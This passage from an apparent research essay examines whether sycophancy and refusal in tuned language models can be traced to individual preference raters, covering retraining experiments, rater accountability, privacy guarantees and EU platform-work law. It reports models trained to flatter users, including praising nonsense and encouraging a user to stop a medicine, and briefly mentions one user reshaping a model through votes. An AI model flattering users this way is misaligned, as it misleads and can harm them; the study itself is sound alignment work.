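The results so far suggest it may be. Rosser and Lee could filter out refusal but not validation of feelings. The same probe method found pairs that led Olmo 2 to comply with harmful requests, but it failed on Olmo 3's sycophancy.

Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reports a similar contrast within one project. Its researchers looked for unwanted lessons in preference data, mostly the Olmo 3 set, before training on it. They restored refusals of harmful requests that DPO would otherwise have weakened, but they could not fully remove another effect of DPO, which taught the model to praise users for profound-sounding nonsense about physics. Goodfire sells a product based on the method, so it has a reason to present the method favorably, but it discloses this failure.

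This is probably because a refusal is visible in the response, so when one response declines and the other complies, the label directly rewards either refusing or complying. With sycophancy, two responses can look equally neutral even though the models that wrote them differ in how easily they give in.

The comparison is inconclusive because the studies differ in their models, datasets, training stages and the behavior they trace. The rule that labeled much of the Olmo 3 data may be unusually good at spreading a generator's habits across every pair. Blank and colleagues found some evidence for this by scoring pairs on how well they match an instruction to be sycophantic. In the rule-labeled data, training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 percentage points more than training on random pairs did. In Tülu 2.5, an older collection of preference data, the highest-scoring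 pairs made the model clearly more sycophantic. Whether sycophancy can be traced may therefore depend heavily on how the developers built the dataset.

Another limitation is that these experiments studied refusals of harmful requests, which developers usually want, rather than over-refusal. Needless refusals could be harder to trace if a model produces them by generalizing from reasonable labels.

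### The experiment on raters

The missing experiment would remove the labels of raters with a high tendency toward a behavior, retrain the model, and compare it with a model retrained after removing equally many labels from matched raters. Some existing work does part of this.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on feedback from different groups of people. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five responses to prompts about gender. The researchers then tuned seven language models with DPO, using equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants.

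Women rated the responses as more toxic than men did, and models tuned on women's ratings improved 3.4 percentage points more on toxicity than models tuned on men's. On emotional awareness, models tuned on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 points more than those tuned on conservatives', and models tuned on white participants' ratings improved 4.7 points more than those tuned on Black participants'. These results seem to be the closest anyone has come to showing that who supplies the feedback changes the tuned model.

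Raters within each group often disagreed about toxicity, with chance-corrected agreement of only 0.33 to 0.44. The study also did not measure sycophancy or over-refusal. Knowing how much two models differ when trained on random splits of the raters would help in interpreting gaps of 3 to 5 points. Some technical choices had larger effects than the rater groups did. For example, keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority votes.

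Other methods act on individual raters, but for a different purpose. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes excluding people whose answers are too inconsistent, and Cai and Li remove users who seem inattentive. In *RE-PO*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate how reliable each rater is and how likely each label is to be correct, then weight the training accordingly. This improved overall win rates, including on MultiPref.

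Their method can also work against a label. Suppose a rater has an estimated reliability of 60%, and the model thinks there is a 90% chance that the other response is better. The probability that the label is correct is then

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.6}{0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.4} = 14\%$$

and training puts 86% of the weight on the opposite choice. If the rater had a sincere minority taste for flattery, the method would partly train the model on the reverse of that taste. This might well reduce sycophancy, but a higher overall win rate would not show whether it had.

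MultiPref would suit the missing experiment. Its raters supplied about 184 labels each, so if one pair in ten is mixed, a typical rater judged about 18 mixed pairs. The auditor could remove the 23 raters, about a tenth of the pool, with the highest estimated tendency to choose agreement. The comparison group would be 23 raters with average tendencies who gave as many labels, judged as many mixed pairs, saw similar topics and response generators, and were about equally attentive.

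The most serious mistake is using the same labels to pick the raters and to train the model. Suppose all 227 raters are identical and choose agreement 54% of the time. By chance, the top tenth will have chosen it in about 75% of their 18 mixed pairs. Removing these raters' labels lowers the pool's rate to about 52%. In the earlier example with a tilt strength of 5, this would cut the tuned model's agreement with mistaken users from 49% to 38%. Removing the matched raters would change almost nothing, so the experiment would look clearly successful even though the raters are all identical.

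To fix this, the auditor can estimate tendencies from half of each rater's labels and use only the other half for training. Removing the top tenth of raters would then have no effect on average if the raters were identical. If they differed modestly, with a spread ($\tau$) of 0.3 in log-odds, the rate would fall from 49% to about 46%. If identical training runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the auditor would need about eight runs without the suspected raters and eight without the matched raters to have a good chance of detecting the difference. With a spread of 1, the rate would fall to about a third, and a couple of runs of each kind would probably be enough.

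## What accountability at the level of raters would require

Suppose a developer ran that experiment on MultiPref and found that a model trained without the 23 suspected raters' labels was clearly less sycophantic. The developer could use the finding to correct its training data, to change how it manages or pays those raters, or to decide who is responsible for harm the model has done. The last two uses may require much stronger evidence than correcting the data does.

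Correcting data means removing, replacing or down-weighting suspect labels. The developer can do this with only rater codes and can undo a mistake by restoring the original labels. Managing raters can mean retraining them, refusing to pay them or ending their contracts, so somebody has to match the codes to names. Assigning responsibility for harm also requires evidence about what people knew and controlled. If a sycophantic model encouraged a user to stop taking a medicine, a rater who had once preferred a flattering comment on a poem could hardly have foreseen it.

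Mistakes also harm some people more than others. Suppose 4 of 200 raters are manipulating their labels, and an audit catches 80% of manipulators but wrongly flags 5% of honest raters. It would flag about three manipulators and ten honest people. Dropping the labels of everyone flagged would remove about 5% of the developer's honest data, which it could replace, but dismissing everyone flagged would leave about ten honest people without that income.

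### The case for checking individual raters

The best reason to check individual raters is that a few people can do damage that doesn't show up in averages. In the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments, one user changed a model for everyone by voting on its responses. A developer that can find such a user can repair the data without discarding everyone else's work.

Even researchers who defend raters accept some checks of this kind. Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022), in *CrowdWorkSheets*, propose questions for documenting how crowdworkers labeled a dataset, and they object to treating crowdworkers as interchangeable. Yet in their hypothetical example, a team collecting toxicity ratings for 20,000 tweets screens out anyone who fails to mark several plainly toxic tweets as toxic, and discards answers that came too quickly. These checks are fairly easy to defend because the team agreed on the right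 answers before it tested anyone, whereas there are no agreed right answers for checking a rater's preference for flattering responses.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue instead for auditing the conditions in which raters work. Developers often check quality by measuring how much raters agree, but this would miss a shift that affects a whole team at once, like the one described earlier. An audit of what each rater saw before making a choice would be more likely to find it. It could also help raters by showing that a punishing work schedule had changed their choices.

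### The case against blaming them

Díaz and colleagues write that crowdworkers have little power over their work. Workers often assume that the clients who commission tasks know best, so they try to guess what clients want when the instructions are ambiguous. Many have no good way to ask. In one survey the paper cites, 94% of crowdworkers had done work that the client rejected or didn't pay for, and unclear instructions were a common reason. Some platforms let clients keep and use the work they reject. Clients can also block workers who give them feedback.

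This evidence is from 2022 or earlier and comes largely from open marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where the median wage in the surveys was roughly $2 an hour. Raters on long vendor contracts, especially experts, may have better pay and more chances to ask questions. But they too could be blamed for following unclear instructions, as the case of Anthropic's early assistant shows.

Penalizing raters for unusual tendencies would probably also make the labels worse. If raters lose work for being far from the average, the safest choice in any pair is the one they expect most others to make. The developer would then be paying raters to guess what the majority prefers, and honest disagreement would disappear from the data. Auditors would later find few differences between raters and might wrongly conclude that they all agreed.

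These objections are strong reasons not to punish or blame raters based on a trace. They matter much less when a developer uses a trace to correct data, although dropping every unusual rater's labels would still exclude minority views.

### Who else could be answerable

Other people's decisions also affect how a rater's choices shape a model's behavior. The vendor recruits the raters, assigns their tasks and sets their workload. Someone writes the instructions. A training team then chooses which responses to compare, how to mix the data and how much optimization pressure to apply.

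In the earlier example with one rater in five, the training team could have prevented the increase in sycophancy by halving the weight on the labels from that fifth of raters. Tuning the model less strongly would have prevented most of the increase. The raters controlled neither setting and may not have known about either.

The increase in sycophancy depended on both the raters' choices and the training team's settings, so a retraining test can't show how to divide responsibility between them. Responsibility depends more on what people knew and had the authority to change. The training team could have measured sycophancy before release, while a rater saw only a few responses at a time. That is a good reason to look first at the training team when a model causes harm, unless a rater deliberately manipulated the labels.

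| Who | What they controlled | Records that would show their part |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | Choices between responses | Labels with stable codes, repeat labels, written reasons |
| Vendor | Recruitment, task assignment, workload, pay, filtering | Task logs, hours worked, rejected work, discarded labels |
| Author of the instructions | What raters should prefer | Dated instructions, examples, messages and answers to questions |
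| Training team | Response generators, data weights, optimization pressure | Data mix, training settings, saved checkpoints, test results |

CrowdWorkSheets covers much of the first three rows. Its questions range from writing the task and choosing annotators to releasing and maintaining the dataset. They include what precise instructions annotators received, how the team checked that these were clear, how much annotators earned, how they could communicate with the team, how individual answers relate to the final labels, and whether annotators can later withdraw their data.

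The framework documents datasets, so it doesn't cover the training team's later decisions, such as how much weight to give the labels. It also doesn't call for a log of who received which task. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list missing records that would fill part of this gap, including task assignments, earlier exposure to distressing material, time on task, breaks, workload and available support. Their audit would also need the dates of changes to the rubric, the model and the vendor's policies.

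### What labels can reveal about a rater

The records that make a trace possible can also expose the rater. If only one rater judges each pair, anyone who knows that a particular person judged a particular pair can look up that person's code, and with it every other label they gave. Having many raters judge the same pairs gives limited protection. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the same 20 pairs, and any two raters make the same choice 60% of the time, independently on each pair. The chance that any given other rater matches all 20 of someone's choices is $0.6^{20}$, or about 1 in 27,000, so somebody who knows those 20 choices could nearly always find the right code.

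Written explanations make it easier to identify a rater. Chen and colleagues could reliably identify an annotator from 50 labels and explanations, though they only had to distinguish between four people. Raters who write their own prompts may also mention their job, health or home town.

Labels can also reveal a rater's beliefs. Suppose half the raters in a pool support a policy, and supporters choose the response favoring it 75% of the time, while opponents do so 35% of the time. A rater who chooses the favorable response in 8 of 10 pairs then has a 98.5% chance of being a supporter. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of investment advisers whose labels could reveal their strategies and attitudes to risk.

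A tuned model may leak some of this information even if the labels stay secret. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* (2026) cites research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in the training data. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) simulates an attack on groups, inferring a region's preferences from a model tuned on average answers to an anonymous survey.

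To reduce the risk, the developer and auditor could work with labels that identify raters only by random codes, while someone else keeps the list that links codes to names. The developer could then correct its data without learning who the raters are. An independent custodian would be a safer keeper of the list than the vendor, which has a reason to blame a rater instead of its own scheduling. The custodian would release a name only after the finding had met an agreed standard. Published datasets should use different codes from the internal records, which would make it harder to follow one person across releases.

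Deleting the codes would prevent most tracing but still leave some information about raters' preferences. In a simulated kitchen task, *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) models differences in preference without annotator IDs, and its method predicted individual users' choices better on average than a single pooled reward model.

### Privacy guarantees that limit a trace

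Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Zhang and colleagues apply it to all the labels from one rater. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ only in that rater's labels, and let $M$ be the training procedure, which involves some randomness. For every set of possible results $O$, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D) \in O] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in O] + \delta$$

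A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. When tracing a behavior to a rater, $O$ could be all models that agree with mistaken users more than 40% of the time. Suppose training would produce such a model 10% of the time if the rater had given different labels. Under the guarantee, the probability with the rater's actual labels is at most 11% for $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 27% for $\varepsilon = 1$ and 96% for $\varepsilon = 3$.

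With a very small $\varepsilon$, nobody could fairly blame a single rater for the model's sycophancy, because one person's labels could not have made it much more or less likely. The same limit protects the model from a single manipulative rater. With $\varepsilon = 3$, the guarantee rules out very little, although one rater's actual effect is usually far below the limit.

The limit is also looser for groups. For 20 raters together, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 becomes 2, and the 11% in the example becomes 74%. A developer could therefore protect each rater strongly and still trace a behavior to a large enough group.

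The simplest way to provide the guarantee is to flip some labels at random. To protect a rater's only label at $\varepsilon = 3$, the developer would keep it with 95% probability. To protect 50 labels from the same rater at the same $\varepsilon$, it would have to keep each one with only 51.5% probability, which makes the labels almost useless.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by averaging the gradients from each rater's labels, comparing the averages across raters, and adding noise to the combined result. In each training step, they keep a rater only if that rater's average gradient is close to those of at least half the sampled raters. This keeps the necessary noise small, but it could exclude an honest minority whose labels push the model in a clearly different direction.

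Stronger privacy still made preference tuning less effective in their tests. They tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to summarize posts, using 50 labels from each of 1,800 simulated contributors, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those from the model before preference tuning. The tuned model won 63% of comparisons at $\varepsilon = 8$, but at the stronger privacy setting of $\varepsilon = 3$ it won only 39%, meaning that preference tuning had made the summaries worse.

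An auditor should check whether a privacy guarantee covers a single preference pair or all the pairs a rater supplied. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) limits the influence of any single pair in HH-RLHF. Under the simplest accounting, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 for one pair becomes 650 for a rater who supplied 6,500 pairs, which gives that rater no meaningful protection.

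Capping each rater's contribution helps, as *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains, but people who contribute more may also supply better data. If Anthropic had capped its early crowdworkers at 500 comparisons each, the 20 most active would have supplied roughly 25% of the data instead of 80%. The dataset would also have shrunk from about 160,000 comparisons to about 40,000, assuming nobody else reached the cap.

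According to *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), a privacy guarantee for the reward model also covers a policy trained against it, as long as the policy's training doesn't use the private labels again. The guarantee doesn't cover the original records, so anyone who holds the labels and rater codes can still estimate what each rater favors, even if removing one rater would barely change the model.

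Other methods also protect the records. *Rank-Aware Differentially Private Release of Listwise Preferences for LLM Alignment* studies local differential privacy, which adds noise to the feedback before anyone collects it. The method in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the original pairs with synthetic ones, labeled by private reward models. A developer that received only the synthetic pairs would have no individual rater's choices to trace.

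### The law in December 2026

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers records about identifiable people. A company that replaces raters' names with codes still has duties under the GDPR if it can link the codes to people. Raters the GDPR covers generally have the right to see their personal data and to have inaccurate data corrected.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, adds more specific protections for paid work in the EU that a digital platform organizes with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. Its introduction lists microwork and crowdwork platforms as examples and includes tagging among their tasks. Paid rating of model responses would probably qualify if a platform organizes it in this way. The directive doesn't protect ChatGPT users who rate answers for free, or paid raters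 working in Kenya or the United States.

The rules apply to automated systems that *support* decisions as well as to those that make them. If a platform's manager used a rater's estimated tendency to suspend the rater's account, these rules would therefore probably apply:

- The platform must tell workers by their first working day which main factors the system uses and how important each one is.
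- A human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account.
- The worker must get written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. This also applies when the platform refuses to pay for work on the basis of such a system.
- If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a substantiated written reply within two weeks.

A platform can't avoid these duties by hiring through an intermediary, because member states must ensure that workers hired this way have the same level of protection. In legal proceedings, courts can order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, which could help a rater who wants to see the instructions or the analysis behind an accusation.

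The directive also bars a platform's automated systems from processing data on a worker's emotional or psychological state, and from processing personal data to infer political opinions, religious beliefs or health. Estimating how often raters choose flattery is probably acceptable, but estimating which raters favor conservative answers about abortion could amount to inferring their political opinions.

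The same restriction makes it harder to test whether distressing work changes raters' choices. A platform could probably log how many prompts about self-harm each rater received, but using the log to infer that a particular rater was distressed could break the rule. Comparing choices across work queues, without estimating anyone's emotional state, would be safer.

Most raters in the EU can't yet rely on all of this. The directive requires member states to pass national laws, and workers generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. Only four countries met the deadline of December 2, 2026 (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had adopted the required laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The fourth country appears to be Lithuania,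 which is listed among the keywords of a Hungarian news report (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*).

The EU's AI Act does little to make raters' part in training visible to the public. It requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The general section of the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) covers the provider, the model, and the types and overall amount of training data, but not raters. Because the summary only has to cover content, a developer could probably comply without disclosing who its raters were or what instructions they had.

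Regulators can learn more, because the AI Act also requires technical documentation on where training data came from and how the developer obtained and selected it. This could cover preference labels. A code of practice that companies can sign provides a form for the documentation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the form marks each item as intended for regulators or for companies that build on the model. The public and the raters may never see the documentation.

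### A minimum standard for acting on a finding

A developer can reasonably correct its data once a finding meets the first five conditions below. The finding should meet all six before the developer does anything that affects a rater's pay, work or reputation.

1. **The auditor fixes the behavior in advance.** The auditor writes down what counts as sycophancy or over-refusal, how to code it, and which prompts and responses to use before looking at any rater's record. Otherwise, the auditor could search through many behaviors until one made a particular rater look bad.

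2. **There are enough labels.** A few dozen comparable mixed pairs are rarely enough for a claim about one person. The auditor should confirm any suspicion on several hundred new ones, or report the result only for a larger group.

3. **The auditor states the false-flag rate.** The report should give the number of innocent raters the audit would be expected to flag, for the whole pool and after every round of testing. "Two of these ten people are probably innocent" is much more useful to a manager than a statement that each result is statistically significant.

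4. **Someone independent examines the instructions.** This person checks the rules, examples and messages that applied on the day of each label. If the rater's choices follow a reasonable reading of the instructions, the developer should change the instructions and leave the rater alone.

5. **A retraining test shows an effect on the model.** The developer runs the experiment described earlier, with matched raters as the control and separate labels for choosing the suspects. A rater who cheats may deserve a warning even if the cheating had no measurable effect, but nobody should then say that the rater caused the model's behavior. For one honest rater among hundreds, the effect will often be too small to detect.

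6. **The rater can reply before the decision.** The rater should see the disputed pairs, the instructions and the false-flag rate in plain language, and should have at least two weeks to answer. This goes further than the Platform Work Directive, under which the written reasons can arrive on the day a suspension begins. Someone with the authority to drop the case should read the reply, and the rater should keep getting paid work in the meantime unless there is strong evidence of deliberate manipulation.
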